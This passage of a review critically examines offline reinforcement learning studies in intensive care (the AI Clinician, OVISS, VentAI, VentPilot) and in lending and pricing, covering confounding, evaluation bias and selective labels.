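Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, try to identify treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. They define a *dead-end* as a state from which death is certain whatever doctors do next. Their method gives a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The negative of the resulting Q-value, *Q*_D, is the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. The safety rule is:

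$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

If at least 80 percent of patients would die after a treatment even with ideal later care, the policy may choose that treatment at most 20 percent of the time. In a true dead-end, where death is certain whatever the treatment, the rule allows no treatment at all, so it can't serve as a complete policy.

With real patients, Fatemi and colleagues used much looser thresholds. They raised a red flag when the estimated minimum risk of death reached 25 percent, using a second network that estimates the chance of recovery as a check. At 24 hours before death, red flags covered over 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent. The test set had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If each contributed one treatment, about 34 flags would be for patients who died and 16 for survivors. The flags for unavoidable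 death 48 hours ahead marked 2.7 percent of the patients who died (about eight people) and 0.2 percent of survivors (about five).

The recorded deaths also include patients who died after doctors disconnected their life support or after they asked for treatment to stop. A model can therefore learn to classify a condition as hopeless partly because doctors stopped treating it. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags alone to deny treatment. The safest use of a flag is to call a doctor to the bedside.

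### Harm to individuals

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm as a worse outcome than the same person would have had under a reference treatment. In its example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the choices. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter. The paper's method subtracts the estimated harm rate, weighted by β, from each reward.

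Nobody receives both treatments at once, so researchers can't tell from the records how many patients were harmed. That number depends on the correlation between patients' outcomes under the two treatments, which researchers must assume. Suppose surgery has an average outcome of 6 and medication 5, both with a standard deviation of 2. Under the bell-shaped distributions that Li and colleagues use, the same records are consistent with surgery harming 36 percent of patients if the correlation is 0, 13 percent if it is 0.9, and nobody if it is 1.

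In 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with β set to 3 and the correlation set to 0, the method cut the estimated harm rate from 27 to 12 percent, while the average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.32. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other correlations. They report a 27 percent harm rate for the ordinary policy every time, even though their formula makes that rate depend on the correlation. Their tests therefore don't show how much the improvement depends on the assumed correlation.

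### Risk thresholds and abstention

A *conformal threshold* is a cut-off chosen on held-out cases so that a stated share of new cases from the same source will fall below it. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applies one to 2.77 million decisions at Waymark, a company that coordinates care for people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. These decisions included whether to phone a member or refer them to a specialist service. The system estimated the risk of an emergency visit or hospital admission and removed decisions with a risk above about 3.8 percent. The harm rate was 1.82 percent overall and 1.15 percent among the 87.9 percent of decisions that remained.

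That difference doesn't mean the threshold prevented any harm. The risk score depends on the person's situation and not on the action, so a harmful referral and a useful phone call would get the same score for the same person. The threshold removes high-risk people, who may need help most. The removed steps had a calculated harm rate of about 6.7 percent, but over half of all adverse events were in the part labelled safe. The guarantee also covers only the share of scores below the cut-off, not the share of people harmed. A useful threshold would need a separate risk score for each action, and even then a calibration based on past decisions might not hold for the new policy's choices.

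A system can also *abstain*, giving no advice when too few similar patients received the recommended action. Yan and colleagues' guardian and Lee and colleagues' deferral rule, both described earlier, do this. Abstention leaves unusual patients without help, and a poor display can make it look like a recommendation. *Trajectory Inspection* notes that the AI Clinician's code defaulted to no treatment whenever doctors had taken every action in a state fewer than five times, which on a screen looks like advice to withhold drugs. Abstention also can't prevent toxic mimicry, because doctors withdraw treatment often enough that the data contain many examples of it.

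### An audit procedure

The following checks need the finished policy, the test records and clinicians with time to read charts.

1. **List the rare actions.** Sort states by how often doctors took the recommended action. When *Trajectory Inspection* did this for a replica of the AI Clinician, one state stood out because its patients had mostly normal measurements. Doctors usually gave 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, while the policy recommended 848 mL plus a vasopressor. Only six patients had received that treatment, and all survived, compared with 148 of the 161 given the usual care. If the treatments were equally good, all six would still survive 60 percent of the time. In the 100 states with the rarest recommendations, doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99, but the policy recommended one in 87.

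2. **Measure dose jumps.** For each drug, subtract the dose the patient is already receiving from the recommended dose, and compare these changes with the doctors' own. Comparing one recommendation with the next isn't enough, because the first can already be far from what the doctor is giving. Include sudden stops as well as increases.

3. **Test whether doses move in the right direction.** Ask clinicians to write down how each dose should change as blood pressure falls, lactate rises or fluid accumulates, and for which patients. Then alter the records, first one measurement at a time and then in realistic combinations, staying within values that occur in the data. Report each drug separately and include every training run. Run the hazard scenarios too, and have a doctor explain each unsafe recommendation that remains.

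4. **Compare results within subgroups.** For each age group, sex, ethnic group and major diagnosis, report unsafe recommendations, abstentions, effective sample size and the estimated difference from the doctors' care. Basu, Patel and colleagues report average past returns by race, but those mostly show which groups had more hospital visits, not whether the new policy helps them. Toxic mimicry needs particular attention here because, as Ren and Liao point out, end-of-life decisions vary between racial and economic groups.

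5. **Give clinicians selected cases with the full notes.** Choose patients with rare or unsafe recommendations, patients whose predicted outcome is far better than what happened, and a random sample. *Trajectory Inspection* describes a woman recovering well from heart surgery, with signs of fluid in her lungs, for whom the policy advised restarting fluids and vasopressors. Another patient died after doctors found advanced lung cancer, yet every simulated course under the policy ended in survival. The reviewers also noticed simulated patients leaving intensive care while still on vasopressors. The researchers then counted these cases and found that they made up 53 percent of simulated discharges ending in survival, compared with 5 percent in the records. Part of the likely cause was a data-processing step that cut long stays off after 20 steps and attached the final outcome there. Correcting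 an error like this produces a new policy, which needs the whole audit again.

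## Judging the evidence from hospitals

The best-known hospital studies of offline reinforcement learning estimate how well a policy would perform using data from patients whom doctors treated without it. Readers can apply most of the checks described so far using only the published figures.

### The AI Clinician's results

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents the system that most later sepsis work copies or criticises. The team trained it on 80 percent of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston. Sorting patients into groups produces different groupings each time, so they built 500 versions, estimated the value of each on the other 20 percent, and kept the one whose estimate had the highest lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive-care units.

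In those units, weighted importance sampling gave the policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 84.5 means that at most about 8 percent of patients would die, about half the actual hospital mortality of 16.4 percent. According to the paper, attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce deaths, so it would be very surprising if changing the doses of two familiar drugs halved deaths.

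The estimate also depended on how the team modelled the doctors' choices. When they rebuilt that model 500 times with the policy fixed, the policy's lower confidence limit was above the doctors' upper limit in 66.4 percent of the runs. In the rest, the two ranges overlapped or the doctors' range was higher.

The concordance result mentioned earlier, that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the advice, drew the most attention. A harmful policy can produce the same pattern if it agrees with doctors mostly about the least ill patients, and the paper's figures suggest that most of the agreement was of this kind. Vasopressor doses matched 58 percent of the time. But doctors gave vasopressors only 17 percent of the time, and the policy would have given them 30 percent of the time. Even if those times never overlapped, both gave none at least 53 percent of the time, so at most 5 of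 the 58 points can come from agreement on an actual dose. The rest involved patients who weren't getting a vasopressor, and they tend to be the least ill.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) acknowledged another flaw in the graph. It averaged each patient's dose differences over the stay, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. The team added a graph of total absolute differences and said that it gives a different picture. That measure has its own problem, because patients who stay longer have more time to accumulate differences.

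### The dispute with Jeter and colleagues

The reply was mainly to *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), by Jeter, Josef and colleagues. They had noticed that in the original paper's comparison of policies, giving no drugs to anyone had a higher estimated value than the doctors' care in most of the 500 versions.

Komorowski and colleagues attributed this to the estimator's bias towards healthier, untreated patients, described earlier. In doing so, they conceded that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited from the same bias, arguing that it would then have recommended no treatment for most patients, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This argument is less convincing, because the AI Clinician still recommends no vasopressor about 70 percent of the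 time, and the bias could raise its estimate in those cases even if it recommends more of the drug in others.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, which they equate to 30 percent mortality, compared with the 40 percent of these patients who died. But for one patient, the policy advised no treatment over a 15-hour period, even though the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of that time. The researchers attribute this to a reward that counts only survival and an evaluation that gives almost no weight to patients who die after treatment the policy would not have given.

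Komorowski and colleagues objected that the critics had chosen a single patient and used a different model, trained on a different group of patients. They also found the case strange, since the patient's own doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. The first objection is fair, because a single graph can't show how often the real AI Clinician does the same. The hazard analysis described earlier is better evidence, because it examined the actual system and found thousands of unsafe recommendations.

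They also defended the survival reward. Trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and treatments that improved short-term measurements had sometimes worsened long-term survival. These findings are a good reason not to reward blood pressure for its own sake, but ignoring a pressure of 50 would still be unsafe, so hard exclusions are useful alongside a survival reward.

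Another argument concerned the external data. Komorowski and colleagues had excluded 331 of 459 intensive-care units for incomplete records, and Jeter and colleagues calculated that only 2.3 percent of the original patients remained. Komorowski's team replied that many hospitals had not recorded infusion rates, and that they had found over 10,000 different free-text labels for one vasopressor. Excluding such hospitals was sensible, but the test therefore provides little evidence about hospitals with poor records.

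Jeter and colleagues found a more serious problem in the results from the remaining hospitals. In the Boston data, mortality nearly doubled when patients got 1.2 litres less fluid than the policy advised, but the same shortfall made no apparent difference in the external data. The reply attributes this partly to noise in the smaller Boston test set and partly to medical uncertainty about whether giving less fluid is harmful. Both explanations are plausible, but if patients did equally well on much less fluid than the policy advised, the external data don't support its fluid doses.

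The reply also offers two pieces of evidence that the model is sound. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of patients had received the recommended action, though in the other 237, nearly a third, 5 percent or fewer had. The team also simulated 2.5 million stays under the doctors' usual behaviour, and the simulated mortality of 22.47 percent was almost identical to the recorded 22.5 percent. This shows that the model reproduces average outcomes under the care it was fitted to, but not that it can predict what happens when care changes.

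The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave. Palmer and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Care*, asked whether giving less would improve survival or whether patients who got less were simply doing better, and none of these tests can answer that question. Komorowski and colleagues accept that the system may have learned some wrong decisions. They describe it as a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready to recommend doses for patients, a far more modest claim than the one in their original title.

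### Later work on the same records

Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, tried to fix some of these problems. They shortened the steps to one hour and modelled the whole range of possible returns, not only the average. They report a recovery rate more than 3 percent higher than the doctors'. But they considered importance sampling unreliable with so few comparable patients, so they instead built a simulator from the transition probabilities in the Boston records. The "superhuman" performance was therefore achieved in a model of the data.

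They also report a failed experiment that is more informative than this result. To choose among 950 ways of grouping patients, they first split the data in half and compared the best achievable value of each state in the two halves. This failed because the treatment that seemed best in one half sometimes didn't occur in the other. They then compared the halves using the doctors' usual treatment instead. This let them choose a grouping, but the treatments that seemed best were still just as poorly supported by the data.

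*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) notes that sepsis policies look good in retrospective evaluation, but clinicians often find their advice spurious. The paper tests whether knowing the doctors' actions helps a model predict how a patient's severity will change. In preliminary results, adding the actions did not significantly improve the predictions. The paper suggests this may be because doctors' actions and patients' outcomes do not vary enough in the records. Treatment may still matter a great deal, but if the records barely show its effect, they are a poor basis for ranking 25 combinations of doses.

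### OVISS

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS) is a more careful study of a narrower decision. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first, and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, if norepinephrine isn't enough. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to add vasopressin. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule indicates whether to start it.

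The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals, then on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table compares the doctors' practice with the rule's advice for the 10,217 patients. The last four rows give medians at the time vasopressin was started.

| | Doctors | Rule |
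|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA organ failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Weighted importance sampling favoured the rule by 31 points of reward (interval 15 to 52) in the validation data as a whole. In the 628 California patients alone, the difference was 15 (−48 to 129). The main result comes from a separate analysis that compared hours when the doctor's action matched the rule with hours when it did not, weighted to adjust for recorded differences between patients. The odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) for care that matched the rule.

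This does not measure the benefit of giving vasopressin to 87 percent of patients. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it, only 338 received it in the hour the rule recommended. Many of the hours in which treatment matched the rule must therefore be ones in which the rule did not recommend starting vasopressin and doctors did not start it. Only 908 patients in the training data received vasopressin, so there were few examples of the decision that the rule most often recommends.

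### What the OVISS reward favours

*OVISS*, a review on The Bottom Line, a website for intensive-care doctors, lists the full reward. Besides the −20 for death and +1 for a lower norepinephrine dose mentioned earlier, the reward includes +1 for each hour of survival, +3 for a fall in SOFA score over the next six hours, and +1 each for improvements in lactate and low blood pressure.

According to the review, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same for survival as one who dies after 44 hours. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly more, 22.8 compared with 21.4. A patient's record in the study also ends once the shock has resolved. If the reward works as described, it favours long illness over quick recovery, because a patient still in shock after 120 hours would score about 70 points for survival.

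The Bottom Line also warns of double counting, because the reward covers several hours ahead and the algorithm already values future hours. If the reward compares each hour's SOFA score with the score six hours later, a single lasting fall would earn 3 points in each of six successive hours. The total of 18 would nearly cancel the penalty for death.

The result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the components equal weights, or when they used two-hour steps. The table shows how the odds ratio for death changed in some of their other analyses.

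| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, adjusted for hospital and unit | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |

Most of these choices had reasonable alternatives, so the weaker results, which the team deserves credit for publishing, merit about as much attention as the main one. The Bottom Line also criticises the team's use of fitted Q iteration, which has no penalty for actions that doctors never took in a given state. It adds that the paper gives no figures for the accuracy of its model of the doctors' behaviour, on which the importance weights depend.

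### Could confounding explain the OVISS result?

The study's greatest strength is that the association appeared in three external datasets. This makes a fluke unlikely, but if doctors everywhere respond to the same unrecorded signs, the same confounding will appear in every hospital. The datasets also differ in ways that are hard to attribute to patients alone. In one, 1 percent of patients were on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 57 percent in another. Murray and colleagues add that researchers can't reliably identify septic shock by the standard definition in two of the external databases.

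Kalimouttou and colleagues also ran two falsification tests, which check for effects that should not exist. In one, they tested whether following the rule affected whether patients died in an odd or even time block, and found no significant effect (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test can reveal a programming error or a badly built model, but it can hardly detect confounding, because a confounder such as an untreated abscess makes death more likely in both odd and even blocks.

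The other test replaced the rule with starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began. This policy had no significant link with mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). The test could detect some confounding, but it isn't a true null comparison, because if early vasopressin helps, starting at two hours should help too. The OVISS rule gives the drug to 87 percent of patients at a median of four hours, so the two policies aren't very different. Either the exact timing matters a lot, or this way of measuring benefit is unreliable.

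The study's E-value is 1.46, which Murray and colleagues consider only moderately reassuring because the data lack several factors that affect both treatment and survival, including antibiotics, culture results and *source control* (removing or draining the infection). This E-value applies to the best estimate, after converting the odds ratio to a risk ratio of about 0.90. For the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect, the same formula gives only 1.27.

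The confounder's links to treatment and to death don't have to be equally strong either. Good source control could explain the whole result if it were only 1.2 times as common when care matched the rule, provided that lacking it tripled the risk of death. Hospital teams that drain abscesses quickly may well add a second drug quickly too. The study's checks also don't include removing patients' prognosis from the reward, a step that erased most of the apparent gain in the stroke study.

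The comparison with simple rules is less useful than it could have been. The three rules started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7, or when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours, and all did worse than the doctors' actual decisions. Murray and colleagues say these thresholds are later than current guidance and suggest a lactate of 2, a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 or six hours instead, which is close to when the OVISS rule typically starts the drug. A doctor could apply any of these earlier thresholds without a computer, so a fair test would check whether the learned rule does better than they do.

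Murray and colleagues also consider the benefit larger than expected from trials. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The odds ratio of 0.81 is closer to this than it looks, because odds ratios exaggerate the difference when deaths are common. About 41 percent of the external patients died. If the odds ratio applied to the whole stay, mortality would fall to about 36 percent, giving a risk ratio of 0.88, just inside the trials' interval. The trials also tested whether the drug helps, while OVISS tried to find the best time to start it, so better timing could in principle produce a larger benefit.

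The kidney result is harder to believe. Matching care was associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). According to The Bottom Line, earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis found little improvement in kidney problems. The large effect in this non-randomised comparison probably reflects differences between the patients, which could also affect the mortality result.

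Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, that confounding may have obscured the true effect, and that the rule does not cover dosing or stopping the drug. They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. The OVISS results are a good reason to run such a trial, but not to start vasopressin in nearly three times as many patients.

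### Moving a policy to the emergency department

Clinicians make many important decisions about sepsis before the patient reaches intensive care. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues therefore examined the AI Clinician using emergency department patients, and asked whether emergency data are adequate for this kind of model (*Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, 2025). The team included Matthieu Komorowski, who led the AI Clinician study, and several OVISS researchers.

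The AI Clinician can place patients in a group they barely resemble, because it describes each patient by 48 variables and always assigns them to whichever of its 750 groups has the nearest centre. Emergency patients have also had fewer tests, so many of these variables have no value yet.

Suppose a hospital fills in each missing measurement with the intensive care average. A newly arrived patient has only ten of 48 measurements, all 1.5 standard deviations worse than average. One group's centre is average on every variable, and another's is 1.5 standard deviations worse on every variable. The patient's ten measurements match the second group exactly, but the 38 filled-in values match the first. The squared distance is therefore 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 to the average group and 38 × 1.5² = 85.5 to the very ill group. The system treats a gravely ill patient as average, and its output does not show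 that only ten of the values were measured.

Four-hour steps are another obstacle, because a patient may receive antibiotics, two litres of fluid and a vasopressor within the first step, before the system has a complete state to base its advice on. A hospital could retrain the model on emergency records, but it would still have to decide what the policy should do while most results are missing.

Practice also varies between hospitals with similar patients. In OVISS, doctors in the California hospitals typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14, while Pittsburgh doctors waited until it reached 0.6. A patient at a dose of 0.3 who has not had vasopressin would be ordinary in Pittsburgh but unusual in California. If the California doctors had particular reasons for holding back in such patients, a rule trained there could include patterns that don't apply in Pittsburgh. Hospitals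 adopting a policy should therefore compare both their patients and their doctors' habits with those in the training data.

### Ventilator settings

Ventilators seem well suited to the method, because staff adjust several settings repeatedly and the machine records them. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) describes VentAI, which chooses the size of each breath, the oxygen concentration, and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. The team developed it on 11,943 periods of ventilation and tested it on 25,086 from another database.

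VentAI's estimated return was 83.3 in the first dataset and 84.1 in the second, compared with 51.1 for doctors. These estimates come from records divided into the same four-hour steps as the AI Clinician's, and they deserve similar scepticism. Some of the advice is plausible. VentAI chose small breaths about three times as often as doctors did, and randomised trials had already shown that smaller breaths save lives in patients with severe lung injury. But this advice may add little to a protocol that already contains it. VentAI also changed the settings more often than doctors did, which would mean more work for staff and more chances for a harmful change.

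VentPilot is a newer system that also considers intensive-care doctors' preferences. Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, describes the results in a Nonalgorithmic commentary, *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The researchers developed the system on 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic.

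After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. No patient's treatment followed VentPilot's advice, so both figures are associations. The Seoul figure also comes from a much smaller group. Fitted Q-evaluation favoured the system too, but Nonalgorithmic stresses that this is a separate result, measured in units of reward, and that the figures for ventilator-free days don't come from it.

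Differences of this size can arise even if the advice has no effect. Suppose patients whose lungs are easy to ventilate average 22 ventilator-free days and those whose lungs are hard to ventilate average 10, whatever the settings. If 60 percent of the patients whose care matched the advice are easy to ventilate, compared with 35 percent of the rest, the matching group will average 3.0 more ventilator-free days (0.25 × 12). Nonalgorithmic raises this possibility, and notes that a doctor may have changed a setting because of something the data captured poorly, which weighting can't correct.

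The VentPilot researchers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for clinical evaluation of safety, usability and impact. A useful next step would be to run the system silently on new patients, recording its advice before anyone knows the outcome. This would show whether the advice is available in time and how often it is unsafe. Measuring a benefit would still require a trial that randomly assigns patients or whole units to care with or without the system.

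### Where unsafe advice has appeared

Hospital studies have found unsafe or ineffective policies under fairly specific conditions, but the evidence varies. Some studies ran policies on simulated patients and measured worse results. Others applied policies to real patients' records and found advice that doctors would struggle to justify, but it is unknown what would have happened if someone had followed it.

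| Condition | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions averaged into four-hour windows | Policies did worse than the clinician they learned from | Simulated diabetes patients |
| State and action taken from the same window | Too much or too little treatment in nearly half of states | Simulated sepsis patients |
| Treatment history missing from the state | Some vasopressor advised at every time point | Advice on sepsis records |
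| Recommended action seen in only six patients | Large fluid dose and a vasopressor for patients with mostly normal measurements | Advice on sepsis records |
| End-of-life care not labelled | Less support advised as lactate rose | Advice on altered sepsis records |
| Reward based only on survival | Low blood pressure left untreated for hours | One patient's record, in Jeter and colleagues' reconstruction |

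The simulations give stronger evidence about cause, because researchers could change one thing at a time and see the result, but weaker evidence about how many real patients would be harmed. The record studies use data from real patients, but a doctor might have rejected the advice, or the patient might have had an unrecorded reason for unusual treatment. The cause is also uncertain in the last two rows.

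The retrospective studies of the AI Clinician, OVISS, VentAI and VentPilot could not have detected harm to patients, because they compared each policy's advice with past care and exposed no patient to its mistakes. The absence of injuries in these studies is therefore not evidence of safety. Murray and colleagues note that OVISS, like most AI tools in critical care, has no reported prospective use. Only studies in which the advice can influence treatment, as in some insulin trials, can measure how often it harms people.

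## Judging the evidence from lending and trading

Lenders and trading firms can experiment more safely than hospitals, but the published evidence on offline reinforcement learning in finance comes largely from past records and simulators. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A trader can look up how the market moved even when nobody made the trade, but the market may change, and a policy learned from last year's prices could then lose money on this year's.

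### Refused applicants have no repayment record

Researchers use the term *selective labels* when a past decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical records. A loan officer interviews them all, lends to the 400 who seem reliable and refuses the other 600. Forty of the borrowers, or 10 percent, default. The lender earns 150 euros on each repaid loan and loses 850 on each default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 15 percent.

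In a learner's data, approved applicants of one type have a 10 percent default rate, so it recommends lending to all 1,000 applicants of that type and predicts a profit of 50,000 euros. But the loan officer had judged the applicants well, and 30 percent of those refused would have defaulted, so lending to everyone would lose 70,000 euros.

*Reject inference* is the lending industry's term for estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. In this example, it means estimating the default rate of the 600 refused applicants. If that rate is 10 percent, lending to everyone earns 50,000 euros, and if it is 20 percent, lending to everyone loses 10,000. The records are the same in both cases, so choosing between the two rates requires an assumption that the records can't test.

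The gap can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from the US online lender Lending Club, which published its refused applications as well as its loans. The company funded 53,367 of 390,644 applications from 2012, and 8,644 of those borrowers (16 percent) defaulted. The default rate for all applicants could be anywhere from 2 percent, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 89 percent, if every one would have defaulted. The company also recorded credit scores and loan amounts differently for the two groups, which makes it harder to find borrowers who resemble the refused applicants.

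A common shortcut is to score refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones. *AI-BAAM* (2025) did this for small businesses in Malaysia. No refused applicant scored as low-risk, and the paper takes this as support for extending the scorecard to new groups of applicants. But nobody saw whether the refused businesses would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model agrees with the bank's staff, and both could be wrong. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik that tested a standard correction for this problem and found that it worked only under narrow conditions.

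### Why better scorecards make the gap harder to fill

A German bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit, accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a study he had co-written, which tried to correct for the missing outcomes of the other 5,780. The correction requires a *shadow variable*, a recorded characteristic that predicts repayment but did not itself influence the lending decision. Because the bank also knows this characteristic for refused applicants, it provides some evidence of how many of them would have repaid, much as the nurse's note provided evidence of severity in the earlier example.

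The original study used the number of months at the current address because it had almost no connection with acceptance, but it also had almost no connection with repayment. Its test statistic was 0.33, well below the 10 that Bücker treats as the minimum for a useful variable. The study estimated that, among applicants with the same record, the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for those who would repay as for those who would not. Bücker's reanalysis gives an approximate range of 1.6 to 630,000, which is consistent with a bank that could barely tell good applicants from bad or one that almost never made a mistake.

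None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked. Bücker explains that a lender tries to use everything that predicts repayment, so any characteristic that predicts it well has probably influenced the decision. The better a lender's scorecard is, therefore, the less its records can show about the people it refused. Bücker found the same problem in 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014. Of the refused applicants, 66 percent had credit scores below 662, the lowest score among funded loans, so no funded borrower had a score as low as theirs.

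Another approach is to assume a limit on how much the bank could have known beyond the record, as the confounding bounds described earlier do. Bücker applied this to 5,908 existing customers and nine scorecard coefficients that had looked statistically significant among accepted applicants. He assumed that applicants who would repay were at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as otherwise identical applicants who would not. Under that assumption, he could confirm the direction of only one coefficient, the one for the lowest credit-bureau class.

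*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the records, the paper can give only a range of possible results unless it makes further assumptions. The most reliable remedy is to lend to some applicants at random, as Monedo did in Spain.

### Past terms reflect the lender's view of risk

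Lenders see how accepted borrowers repay, but they don't set interest rates and credit limits at random. In a hypothetical portfolio of 1,000 card customers, half have secure jobs. Staff learn which customers these are from unrecorded phone calls, and they mostly raise the limits of the secure customers.

| Customers | Limit raised | Defaulted | Limit unchanged | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
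| Secure job | 400 | 12 (3%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Insecure job | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 32 (6.4%) | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |

Raising the limit makes both groups more likely to default. But the learner is given only the bottom row, in which customers with raised limits default less often, so it raises everyone's limit and predicts 64 defaults. The true number would be 115, compared with 74 under the staff's decisions and 60 if nobody's limit had gone up. Confounding makes a harmful action look safe here, whereas in the hospital example it made a useful drug look harmful.

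Interest rates usually have the opposite bias. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so high rates appear to cause more defaults than they do. *A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (Bockel-Rickermann, Verboven and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks use a fixed grid to set a base rate for each risk group, after which a clerk may give a discount based on a personal impression of the customer. If clerks rarely give discounts, the bank has almost no data on how similar customers respond to other rates. Frequent discounts provide more variation to learn from, but they may depend on unrecorded conversations.

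The team tested pricing methods on partly simulated data from Belgian mortgage applications. Conventional methods did badly when past prices depended strongly on customers' characteristics, while methods designed for causal questions did better. But the researchers relied on the assumption that the data contained everything that had influenced the price, which they say is easily violated in practice. The experiment therefore shows that better methods can correct for a pricing rule based on recorded information, but it doesn't show that they can correct for a clerk's private knowledge.

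*Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables* (2023) tries to deal with the private knowledge by using a variable that shifts the price, such as the annual percentage rate. Unlike an ordinary instrument, this variable may also affect the outcome in ways other than through the price. The method must instead assume that the hidden factors that make some borrowers more sensitive to price are unrelated to how the lender set past prices. That assumption fails if clerks give discounts to customers who seem ready to walk away.

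### Pricing car loans

*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* applies conservative Q-learning (CQL) to about 200,000 approved applications to an online car lender in the United States. The state includes the applicant's credit score, the size and length of the loan and competitors' rates. The action is the interest rate, and the reward is the expected profit. The learned policy cut the average rate from 6.8 to 5.9 percent and raised estimated profit by 21 percent compared with the lender's actual prices.

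That estimate depends on a model of how likely each applicant is to accept a given rate. Khraishi and Okhrati, who wrote the paper, fitted their main model to the full dataset, including the applications they used for testing. When they tried other models, the estimated gain ranged from 5 to 24 percent, with an average of 13. They also found no information on how the lender had set its prices, so nobody can tell which unrecorded factors might have biased these models. In their example, an applicant who has just lost a job accepts a poor rate for fear of not getting another offer. This applicant looks insensitive to price and is also more likely to default.

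The data don't show who repaid, so Khraishi and Okhrati estimated each applicant's chance of default from the credit score, using a dataset that was not specific to car loans. They assumed that the lender loses half the money when a borrower defaults, and that changing the rate doesn't change how risky the people who accept it are. But risky borrowers may be less put off by high rates, so a lender that raises its rates may end up with riskier customers. Since this policy mostly lowers rates, leaving out this effect could make its gain look smaller than it is, but would make a policy that raised them look better than it is.

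Comparing CQL with a simpler method is more informative. Lenders can model how applicants respond to price, then choose the rate with the highest expected profit for each applicant, without reinforcement learning. This method gained 34 percent when the researchers evaluated it with the same type of model it used to set prices. With other models, its result ranged from a 7 percent loss to a 34 percent gain and averaged 12.6 percent. CQL's average was almost the same, so its advantage was a narrower range of results.

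Khraishi and Okhrati also simulated applicants' responses, which let them calculate the best possible profit. The table shows what percentage of that profit each policy earned.

| How simulated applicants respond to price | Past prices | CQL | Simpler method |
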